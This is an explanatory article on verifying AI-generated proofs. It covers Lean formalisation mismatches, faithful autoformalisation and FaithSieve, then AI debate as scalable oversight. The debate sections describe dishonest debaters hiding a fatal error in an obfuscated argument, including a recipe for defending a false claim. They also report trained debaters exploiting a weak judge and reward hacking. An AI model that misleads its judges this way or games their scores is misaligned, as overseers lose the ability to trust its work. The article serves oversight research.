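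The two proofs also use different mathematics. The paper cites a theorem from the literature to control the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operators, which involves an extra derivative, and this derivative is the source of A. The Lean proof is better in one respect, because its bound holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every moment. But it doesn't check the paper's use of the cited theorem, and citations are a likely place for an error, judging by what the First Proof referees found in other AI-written proofs.

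Bastounis and colleagues had help from GPT-6 Astra, which had also formalised the proof. When they asked it about each passage, it identified the discrepancy in just over three minutes. But they had told it where to look, and they had to confirm its answers by closely reading both texts by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

#### How much the mismatches matter

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. Based on preliminary checks, they also expect substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but they give no example.

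OpenAI's approach is defensible, because people who formalise proofs by hand also take easier routes when they find them, and a theorem needs only one valid proof. OpenAI's repository describes its contents as formalisations of the "results" in the papers, which is true of the main theorems. But a reader could easily count Lemma 8.6 as a result too. OpenAI could remove the doubt by listing which lemmas in the paper have an exact counterpart in Lean.

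The written proof still needs ordinary refereeing. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but said the result would be important if it survived further scrutiny. Shortly after the announcement, International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute hadn't accepted it. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the institute's prize.

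Mathematicians have also complained that they can learn little from the manuscript, and the mismatches make this worse. A reader who is stuck on the pressure bound and opens the Lean file for help will find a different inequality with a different proof. Reading the Lean code instead of the paper is hardly practical for long results. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Bastounis and colleagues mention, runs to 13 million lines.

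The practice is spreading anyway. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean also plays a major role in the work of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who settled a related question about the Euler equations at about the same time.

### When the statement itself is wrong

So far, the formal theorem has matched the written one and only the proofs have differed, but a translator can also get the theorem wrong. Bastounis and colleagues imagine a translator that is given "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and mistakenly writes "prime" instead of "odd". The new statement is also true and has a proof, which Lean accepts.

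In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Members of the Lean community soon objected. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy looked through them and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent examined the folder on algebraic geometry and concluded that the system had proved only what was already in Mathlib. Both readers examined only parts of the collection, so their findings don't give an error rate for all 26 books. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mostly with other AI models, but missed these errors.

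A wrong statement is more harmful in a shared library than in a single paper. If a mistranslated theorem entered Mathlib, later authors would cite it under its familiar name and write proofs that compile but don't establish what they thought they had proved.

Definitions can also go wrong in a subtler way. Suppose a textbook defines N as the smallest n for which a particular equation containing a number n has no solution in natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

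If the equation is 2x + 2y = n, then n = 0 has the solution x = y = 0, but n = 1 has none. So N is 1, r is 1/2, and both sides of the identity are 9/4. If the equation is x + y = n, every n has a solution, such as x = n and y = 0, so N does not exist and the remark about r is meaningless.

Bastounis and colleagues give a Lean translation of the second case that compiles anyway. It uses `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The code therefore takes N to be 0 and r to be 1, and Lean accepts the identity. Lean programmers know about such default values, but a reader who knows only the textbook would have no reason to suspect them.

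### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues turn this example into a theorem. To translate the textbook faithfully, a program would have to determine whether N exists. They prove that no program can do this for every equation with nine or more unknowns, and that the task is harder than the halting problem.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Suppose a translator could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. For any single n, the translator could write a program that tries all possible solutions and stops when it finds one, then ask the oracle whether that program stops. It could do this for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The translator would eventually find N if it exists, but otherwise the search would go on forever without ever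 showing that N doesn't exist.

The theorem rules out every other method as well as this obvious one. Bastounis and colleagues add more layers to the definition ("for every a there is a b such that ...") to construct questions that stronger and stronger oracles cannot handle, with no upper limit. This is why they say informally that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem.

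The summary is much broader than the theorem. The theorem concerns a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a correct statement that none exists. It doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes replies "I can't tell". It also doesn't show how often ordinary mathematical texts contain definitions of this kind. Authors normally prove that a number exists before they use it, and the translator can then translate that proof.

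A human referee couldn't settle every such case either, but wouldn't need to, because the referee would ask the author to show that N exists. A translator could do much the same by adding "N exists" to the Lean theorem as a premise. Although this arguably changes the text, which states the identity without any condition, it lets a judge see the author's hidden assumption.

Programmers work around the halting problem in a similar way. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, but a programmer can prove that a particular program stops by identifying a quantity that decreases as it runs, as Turing proposed in 1949.

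The theorem also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, because there is nothing ambiguous about four derivatives. The model found a different proof, and the loop accepted it because it compiled, a criterion developers can change.

### Three ways to keep the translation close to the text

One remedy is to translate the Lean statement back into prose and compare it with the original. HERMES (Ospanov et al., 2025) checks its formal statements this way while a model works through a problem. This should catch errors such as translating "odd" as "prime".

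But Bastounis and colleagues object that someone then has to check the back-translation too, and whether its reasoning corresponds to the original. In the `sInf` example, a model would probably translate `sInf` as "the smallest n such that", which is almost exactly the textbook's wording. Comparing the two texts would therefore not reveal the default value of 0.

Another remedy is to formalise smaller pieces. Safe, introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2025, writes a separate Lean statement for each step of a solution and tries to prove it. In the polynomial example, the claim p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² would become its own statement. No proof of it exists, and a different proof that p(x) isn't negative wouldn't help.

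*Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) describes a two-stage method. A model first writes down, in order, the formal states that the written argument passes through, and then looks for Lean tactics that lead from each state to the next. The finished proof therefore has to follow the same sequence as the text. The weak point is the first stage, where the model can correct the author's mistake while writing down the states.

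### FaithSieve

FaithSieve, by Wang and colleagues, combines these ideas to find the first faulty step in a written proof. It shares two authors with Chain of States. VeriCoT, described earlier, also formalises individual steps, but mainly to supply unstated premises.

FaithSieve has to deal with two kinds of mismatch between a written step and its Lean version. A locality mismatch occurs when Lean proves something broader than the step, as when a proof that a implies c hides a flaw in the step from a to b. FaithSieve handles this by dividing the proof more finely. A semantic mismatch occurs when the Lean statement differs in meaning from the step, so FaithSieve scores each translation before using it.

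#### From written steps to obligations

A model first splits each written step into smaller ones. It is instructed not to correct mistakes and to keep words such as "only" and "unique", which can determine whether a claim is true. In an audit of 50 proofs, human experts found that the split preserved the first error in 43.

The model then arranges the result as a tree of proof states, with a branch for each case. The average olympiad proof has about 16 transitions between states. Checking all of them in Lean would take a lot of computation, so the model first gives each a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It then examines the earliest transition scoring above 0.6 and up to six transitions before it. In a test on 25 faulty proofs, the selected transitions included the first error in 23.

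Each selected transition becomes one or more obligations, which are explicit statements of what has to be true for the transition to be valid. The type of transition determines what the obligation must cover:

| Type of transition | What has to be true | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| New fact | The fact follows from the current assumptions | m = 2k and n = 2j, so m + n = 4k |
| Case split | The cases cover every possibility | n = 3k and n = 3k + 1, with n = 3k + 2 left out |
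| Witness (a specific example offered as proof that something exists) | The example has the required property | X² + 7 = (X² + 2)² + 1 + 1 + 1 |
| New fact and new goal | The fact holds, and the new goal is enough to prove the old one | The proof uses the fact to reach the goal before establishing it |

The witness in the third row comes from one of the proofs Wang and colleagues tested. At X = 1, the left side is 8 and the right side is 12.

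The types help with faults that have no obvious location, such as the missing case in the earlier example about divisibility by 3. When an obligation covers the whole case split, a judge can check whether a case is missing.

#### Scoring a translation

If an obligation is a plain calculation with numbers, such as 3 + 4 = 7, a small program checks it. Otherwise, a model writes a Lean statement, and a second prompt compares the statement with the obligation. The comparison gives three scores from 0 to 1: P for how well the translation preserves the premises, Q for the conclusion, and H for the statement as a whole. The faithfulness score is

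√(P × Q) × H

H is the average of five scores: whether the translation concerns the same step, whether it concerns the same objects, whether its implications run in the same direction, whether premises and conclusions keep their roles, and whether it is a real mathematical statement instead of an empty one.

Suppose FaithSieve is checking the faulty factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and the translator changes it to (x − 1)²(x + 1). The premises are unchanged, so P is 1. The conclusion has similar symbols but a different meaning, so it scores 0.25 under the scoring guide. If "same objects" also scores 0.25 and the other four aspects score 1, H is 0.85. The total is √0.25 × 0.85, or about 0.43.

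FaithSieve also requires minimum scores on direction, roles and the conclusion, because a translation can have a high total and still change the meaning. If everything matched except the direction of an implication, the total would still be 0.8, although the Lean statement might be the converse of what the author wrote. When a translation fails, the model gets a report of what changed and tries again.

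The system looks for a Lean proof only after a translation passes. It tries to prove the statement if the step looks sound, or the opposite if the step looks wrong. A search that runs out of time counts as inconclusive. The system then reports the earliest written step with reliable evidence against it. If no step has such evidence, it has a model weigh all the evidence.

#### Results

FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict, including the position of any first error, on 81.43% of 350 olympiad problems, compared with 72.29% for a direct reading. On 200 university problems, it raised this score, called exact accuracy, from 75.0% to 84.5%. It did best in linear algebra, where it judged all 40 problems correctly, and worst in convex analysis, where it judged 60% of 30 problems correctly.

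Most of FaithSieve's improvement over the direct reading on the olympiad problems came from wrongly rejecting fewer sound proofs and locating errors better. It wrongly rejected 14 of the 153 sound proofs, compared with 33 for the direct reading. But each accepted eight of the 197 faulty proofs. On the university problems, FaithSieve accepted six of the 70 faulty proofs, compared with four for the direct reading. A judge who mainly wants to avoid accepting faulty proofs would therefore gain little from using it.

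Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives exact accuracy on the olympiad problems.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading of the proof | 72.29% | 53.71% |
| Tree of states, without separate reviews or Lean | 75.71% | 65.71% |
| Small transitions reviewed in prose, without Lean | 73.43% | 71.14% |
| Lean, but with the original large steps | 60.86% | 62.29% |
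| Lean, with the faithfulness check loosened or off | 70.86% | 70.86% |
| Full system | 81.43% | 74.00% |

For GPT-5.4, adding Lean to the prose reviews added eight points, but only with the faithfulness check. Without that check, the system did slightly worse than a direct reading, so unfaithful Lean evidence was worse than no Lean evidence. For the much smaller Qwen model, small transitions and prose reviews provided 17 of the 20 points gained. These comparisons reuse the full system's intermediate results, so they show the effect of removing a part at the end better than they show how a system built without that part would perform.

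FaithSieve uses a lot of computation for the task, about 125,000 tokens per problem with GPT-5.4, which is 137 times as many as a direct reading. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. On 200 reasoning problems from another collection, Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.0% with FaithSieve, but 51.0% when it used the same number of tokens for 241 separate readings and took the most common verdict.

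The number of tokens needed wouldn't rule out using such a system on research papers. At 16 transitions per proof, 125,000 tokens comes to about 8,000 per transition. A paper with 10,000 transitions would then take around 80 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 130 billion that OpenAI's agents used to find the Navier–Stokes proof. This is a rough estimate, since research-level steps are harder to formalise and many would need definitions that Mathlib lacks. The test proofs were also much easier to examine, since GPT-4o wrote them for olympiad and textbook problems.

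#### Who judges whether the translation is faithful?

A more serious limitation is that all the faithfulness scores come from a language model. Wang and colleagues had two human experts review 135 Lean statements without knowing the model's scores.

| Experts' judgement | Model accepted | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful (115) | 105 | 10 |
| Unfaithful (20) | 13 | 7 |

Of the statements the model accepted, 89% were faithful, but accepting every statement would have given 85%. The model accepted 13 of the 20 unfaithful statements (65%). Some added assumptions, some weakened the claim, and some were trivially true. With only 20 unfaithful statements, the true rate could be well above or below 65%. Still, a rate that high is hard to reconcile with the ten-point drop in accuracy when the check was loosened. Part of the explanation may be that the full system had already sent many bad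 translations back for repair.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the check doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and that anyone using the Lean evidence should be able to trace it back to the original claim. One of their examples shows why. A written solution had derived 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, and concluded that a = 4/3. FaithSieve translated the step, and Lean proved that a is not 4/3. In explaining this result, they write that adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 24, so a = 4/5. But 20 + 28 is 48, so a is 8/5. The Lean theorem is correct with either value, so checking it again would not reveal the mistake in the explanation.

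## What can a judge do when every state looks plausible?

Suppose an argument rests on 100 independent claims, and a careful judge finds each one 99% likely to be true. The chance that all 100 are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the conclusion is true only when every claim is, a judge who accepts each claim will accept a conclusion that is probably false. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the judge would need each claim to be about 99.9% likely, and few people can tell 99% from 99.9% by reading a claim.

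The judge needs someone who has a reason to look for the fault and can say which claim to examine. Checking every claim separately doesn't help, because no single claim looks wrong.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed getting this help from a debate between two AI systems. One defends an answer, the other attacks it, and a human judge decides who wins. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from code review. A coding system submits a change to a program that is too large for a person to review in full, and a second system looks for faults:

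1. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coding system traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function.
4. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library.

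The judge can now look up the version number and decide the debate without understanding the rest of the code. If each round splits the disputed claim into ten smaller ones and continues with one, six rounds narrow a million small claims to one. The search resembles refereed delegation, but a person answers the last question, so it can be one that no program can answer.

The 2018 proposal included a proof that honest debaters win, but the proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. An honest debater with limited computing power may not know which claim to attack.

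### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Every judge had passed a short test of attention and critical reasoning but had failed at least one easy physics question, so the debate problems were hard for them.

At first, dishonest debaters did well by being evasive or by changing what a word meant when challenged. New rules dealt with these tactics, for example by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent about an earlier statement. (With human debaters, a teammate can play the copy.) The copy hadn't seen the later debate, so it couldn't pick the meaning that best suited the part of the argument under attack.

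Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument, and they had no remedy for it.

#### Knowing that a fault exists without finding it

An honest opponent can be certain that there is an error and still be unable to point to it. For example, if n is an odd prime, 2^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. For n = 91, repeated squaring gives a remainder of 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't identify its factors.

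Now suppose that a dishonest debater says 91 is prime and offers two claims:

1. No number from 2 to 5 divides 91.
2. No number from 6 to 9 divides 91.

Together these would prove the point, because a number that isn't prime always has a divisor no larger than its square root. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false, and for 91 can quickly find which by trying 7. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. So the honest opponent can prove that the argument is wrong but can't say which half contains the error.

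A judge might notice that this argument requires solving a famously hard problem, so Barnes and Christiano don't think that this example would defeat debate in practice. They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because its condition isn't met. So exactly one claim is false, and neither side knows which. The debater can then split each claim in a similar way, using new statements of unknown truth, and exactly one claim will still be false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, each with a 127/128 (99.2%) chance of being true.

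These claims are about as plausible as the 100 in the opening example, yet the conclusion is certainly false. The two examples differ in how the errors are related. If 100 claims are each 99% likely, the chance that all are true is 37% when they are independent, 0% when exactly one is false, and 99% when they are all true or all false together. A judge who rules on each claim separately can't tell these cases apart.

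#### Sound arguments look the same

Honest arguments about the physics problems were also long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two arguments and already had around 30 claims in each. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' largest disagreement about a claim was about 100% against 96%. To favour the honest side on such a claim, the judge would often have to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

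This leaves the judge without a good rule. If the critic has to name an error, obfuscated arguments win. But if the critic only has to say that there must be an error somewhere, a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument, including a sound one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish a claim only if the argument is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

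### Writing out the whole argument

One answer is to make the defender write out the full argument in advance, in steps that a human could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), also by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, requires this. The debater in the logic example couldn't assert A without giving a complete argument for it. An honest opponent can read all the steps and point to a faulty one, and the judge rules on that step.

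The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest defender and the judge. The defender needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. For a contract written by an AI system, people would assess the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. The paper extends the result to judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question, and the main theorem of that part is formalised in Lean.

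The disadvantage is the length of the written argument. In the code-review example, the coding system would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Some knowledge may also be impossible to write down this way. Barnes and Christiano point out that long experience often makes experts rightly 90% confident of something, even though they can't give an argument whose every step a layperson could verify.

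*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-prover protocols for the same kind of computation. Like the succinct proofs described earlier, these protocols need no opponent.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's 2025 paper (revised July 2026) keeps the short debates but gives the two sides different jobs. The prover defends an answer and splits it into subclaims. The estimator only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true, not find the fault. The prover then chooses which probability to contest.

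#### The protocol

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. The prover gets a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover splits its claim into subclaims. It also states whether the estimator's probability for the claim was too low, too high or about right.
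3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one affects the others.
4. A second random draw, using these probabilities, determines which subclaims to treat as true, and a program works out whether the claim would then hold. If the prover said "too low", it receives 1 minus the estimator's earlier probability when the claim holds, and loses that probability when it doesn't. If the prover said "too high", the signs are reversed. The estimator gains whatever the prover loses.
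5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues with it.
6. In the last round, a human judge rules on the remaining claim, and the same payment rule applies to the ruling.

The payments grow from round to round. To see why, suppose that a true claim depends on two true subclaims and that the payments double each time, from 1 to 2 to 4. The table shows an honest prover's average reward.

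| What the estimator does | First draw | Second draw | Judge's ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 100% to everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives the claim 30%, then each subclaim 100% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Gives the claim 30%, then each subclaim 65% | 0.3 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

In the second row, the estimator contradicts itself. Its estimates for the subclaims imply that the claim is certain, which is 0.7 above its estimate for the claim itself, so it loses 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. In the third row, the estimator stays consistent by giving each subclaim a 35% chance of being false and ruling out that both are false. The prover contests one subclaim, the judge finds it true, and the prover receives 4 × 0.35 = 1.4. In both rows, the dishonest estimator saves 0.7 on the first draw but loses twice as much later.

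#### What happens to an obfuscated argument

Now suppose that the prover defends the false claim F with "A" and "if A, then F". The estimator correctly gives F a probability of 0, so the prover gets nothing from the first draw. The estimator then gives each subclaim a 50% chance of being the only true one. This is consistent with F being false, so the prover gets nothing from the second draw either.

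The prover contests the probability of A as too low. If the judge finds that A is true, the prover gains half the final payment, and if A is false, it loses the same amount. On average it gains nothing unless it knows better than the estimator whether A is true. But the estimator in the proof can consult the prover's strategy when it makes its estimates, so it can use that knowledge too.

The prover now has to find an error in the estimator's probabilities, and the honest opponent no longer has to find an error that nobody can find.

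#### The two guarantees

Under the completeness result, an honest prover earns at least a known minimum on average if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument meets a condition called stability. This holds however much computing power the estimator has. In the example above, the minimum is 1.

The soundness result covers dishonest provers. For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to the minimum times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error. In the example, a prover that is right 70% of the time would get at most about 0.7. This holds even if the prover's arguments are obfuscated or unstable, so instability makes the protocol less useful without making it less safe.

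Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two results to predict how training would end. Suppose the prover can answer all the subclaims on at least 99% of questions, and its arguments are stable on at least 99%. Suppose also that training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator plays its best reply to the prover's strategy, and the prover's choice of strategy accounts for that reply. The prover then gives wrong answers to fewer than 5% of the questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training the estimator for several updates after each update to the prover.

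The guarantees concern averages over many questions, so the judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate. The estimator has to consider every combination of answers to the subclaims. With 10 subclaims there are 1,024 combinations, and with 30 there are more than a billion, so each round can have only a few subclaims.

The soundness proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimates wherever the prover could distinguish them from the true answers. Nobody can run this procedure, because computing the true answers takes exponential time. The finished estimator is small, but ordinary training would have to find it another way.

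### Stability

An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If the estimator is wrong by at most ε about each subclaim, it can be wrong by at most ρ × ε about the conclusion.

Suppose an argument has 100 true claims and the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. The table shows how far the estimated probability of the conclusion can fall if the estimator makes the most damaging assumption about how the errors are related.

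| The conclusion needs | Largest possible fall | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 claims | 100 percentage points | 100 |
| Any 51 of them | 2 percentage points | 2 |
| Any one of them | 1 percentage point | 1 |

In the first row, the estimator estimates that exactly one claim is false, which makes the conclusion impossible. In the second, it gives a 2% chance that half of the claims are false. When medical researchers combine many trials, they test for something similar by leaving out each trial in turn and checking whether the overall result changes.

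The rewards must grow by a factor of ρ each round to offset the way errors spread. The honest prover's advantage therefore shrinks as the debate gets deeper, and it takes on the order of ρ^d debates of d rounds to get a useful training signal. With ten subclaims per round and three rounds, that is about 8 debates if ρ is 2, but 1,000 if every subclaim is necessary and ρ is 10. An opponent who picked subclaims at random would also need about 1,000 debates to find a fault, so the protocol has no advantage when ρ is 10.

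#### The error in the first version

The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly in its main theorem. The definition considered only estimates in which the probability of each subclaim, given the answers to the earlier ones, was nearly right. An estimator can be nearly right about each subclaim overall and still get these conditional probabilities badly wrong.

Suppose a conclusion needs at least two of three subclaims to be true, and all three are. If the estimator assigns each an independent 10% chance of being false, the conclusion has only a 2.8% chance of failing. But the estimator could instead assign a 15% chance that exactly two of the three, picked at random, are false. Each subclaim still has a 10% chance of being false, since 15% × 2/3 = 10%, but now the conclusion has a 15% chance of failing. The first definition didn't account for this second kind of estimate,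 so it made the argument look more stable than it is.

The revision uses the overall (marginal) probability of each subclaim and allows the estimator to relate the errors in any way. The original definition required errors to shrink between the subclaims and the conclusion, so ρ was less than 1. Under the revised definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever the subclaims can affect the conclusion, and in this example it is 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the new ρ corresponds to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity mathematicians already use to study functions with yes-or-no inputs.

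#### Correct arguments that lose

The protocol fails to reward some correct arguments. Suppose an honest prover gives a sound argument that needs all 100 of its claims, and the payments only double each round. A dishonest estimator can assign each claim a 99% probability of being true and say that exactly one is false. This denies the prover its reward on the first draw. When the prover contests a claim and wins, it gains only 1% of the final payment, far too little to make up for the loss. An honest estimator would respond to an obfuscated argument in exactly the same way, so the sound argument loses too.

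Authors can make some arguments more stable by giving several independent pieces of evidence for each claim. Suppose an argument has 100 claims and each piece of evidence is right 90% of the time. With one piece per claim, the chance that the evidence is right about every claim is about 1 in 38,000. With nine pieces per claim and a majority vote, each claim is 99.9% reliable, and the chance of being right about all 100 rises to about 91%.

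But nine articles that all rely on the same study count as one piece of evidence. The protocol doesn't check independence, so someone has to establish it another way. If a prover makes its arguments stable by voting, the safety of the result also depends on that independence.

### Why a formal proof can be long

One false step can invalidate a mathematical proof, but a formal proof can have a million steps without becoming less certain. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the rules, and otherwise rejects it, so small doubts don't accumulate as they do across the 100 claims that are each 99% likely.

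The kernel might have a bug, but that is a single risk for the whole proof and doesn't grow with the number of steps. A reader who is 99.9% confident in the kernel can be about 99.9% confident that a proof follows the rules, whether it has ten steps or ten million. The machine also checks every step, so nobody has to guess where a fault might be. The remaining doubts are about the statement and its translation, and these don't grow with the number of steps either.

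Listing the premises next to each written claim makes the claim easier to check, but it doesn't remove the last 1% of doubt about whether a witness is reliable or a trial applies to a patient. Those doubts add up when a conclusion depends on every claim in a chain.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and to use prover-estimator debate for the rest, such as scientific claims that depend on many noisy measurements. They call this an optimistic hope, because some important arguments may be both delicate and impossible to formalise. They also leave open whether a better protocol could work without stability.

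### Experiments with human and model judges

Recent experiments have mostly tested simpler debates, which don't split an argument into subclaims with probabilities. Many of these experiments use "consultancy" as the baseline, in which one system argues for its answer without an opponent.

#### Weak models judging stronger ones

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The last column compares debate with consultancy using macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions.

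| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
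| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The first result depended on the instructions, and the gain was 7.3 points with simpler ones. The last two changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the three successful pairs, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions because the critic gave it something specific to check, such as an input on which the code fails. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic had joined the debate. This explanation is a hypothesis, since it is based on only five pairs.

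Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit. That may not be true of longer arguments. A program can check every answer in this experiment, and a wrong answer often has a fault that the critic can show directly, so the results provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments.

#### People and panels

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 507 people divided among five conditions. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, both before and after a discussion. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

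Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is encouraging, but people still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time after a debate. Combining several people's answers in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was somewhat informative. Among people who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right, but only 28% of judgements met that threshold.

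Results for model judges were mixed. When Carro and colleagues didn't give the models a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

Adding more copies of the same judge didn't solve the problem. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, so their votes aren't independent evidence.

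#### Training with debate

Prover-estimator debate is a training method, so the most relevant experiments reward models for winning debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, a second criticises it, and the first replies before a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe the study as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's scores. Reward hacking means learning to earn high scores without doing the task well. They also cite Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters with a weaker model as judge. The debaters became more accurate at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

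*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the systems work together, instead of competing, to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This may discourage misleading rhetoric, but the systems still can't show the judge a fault that neither of them can find.
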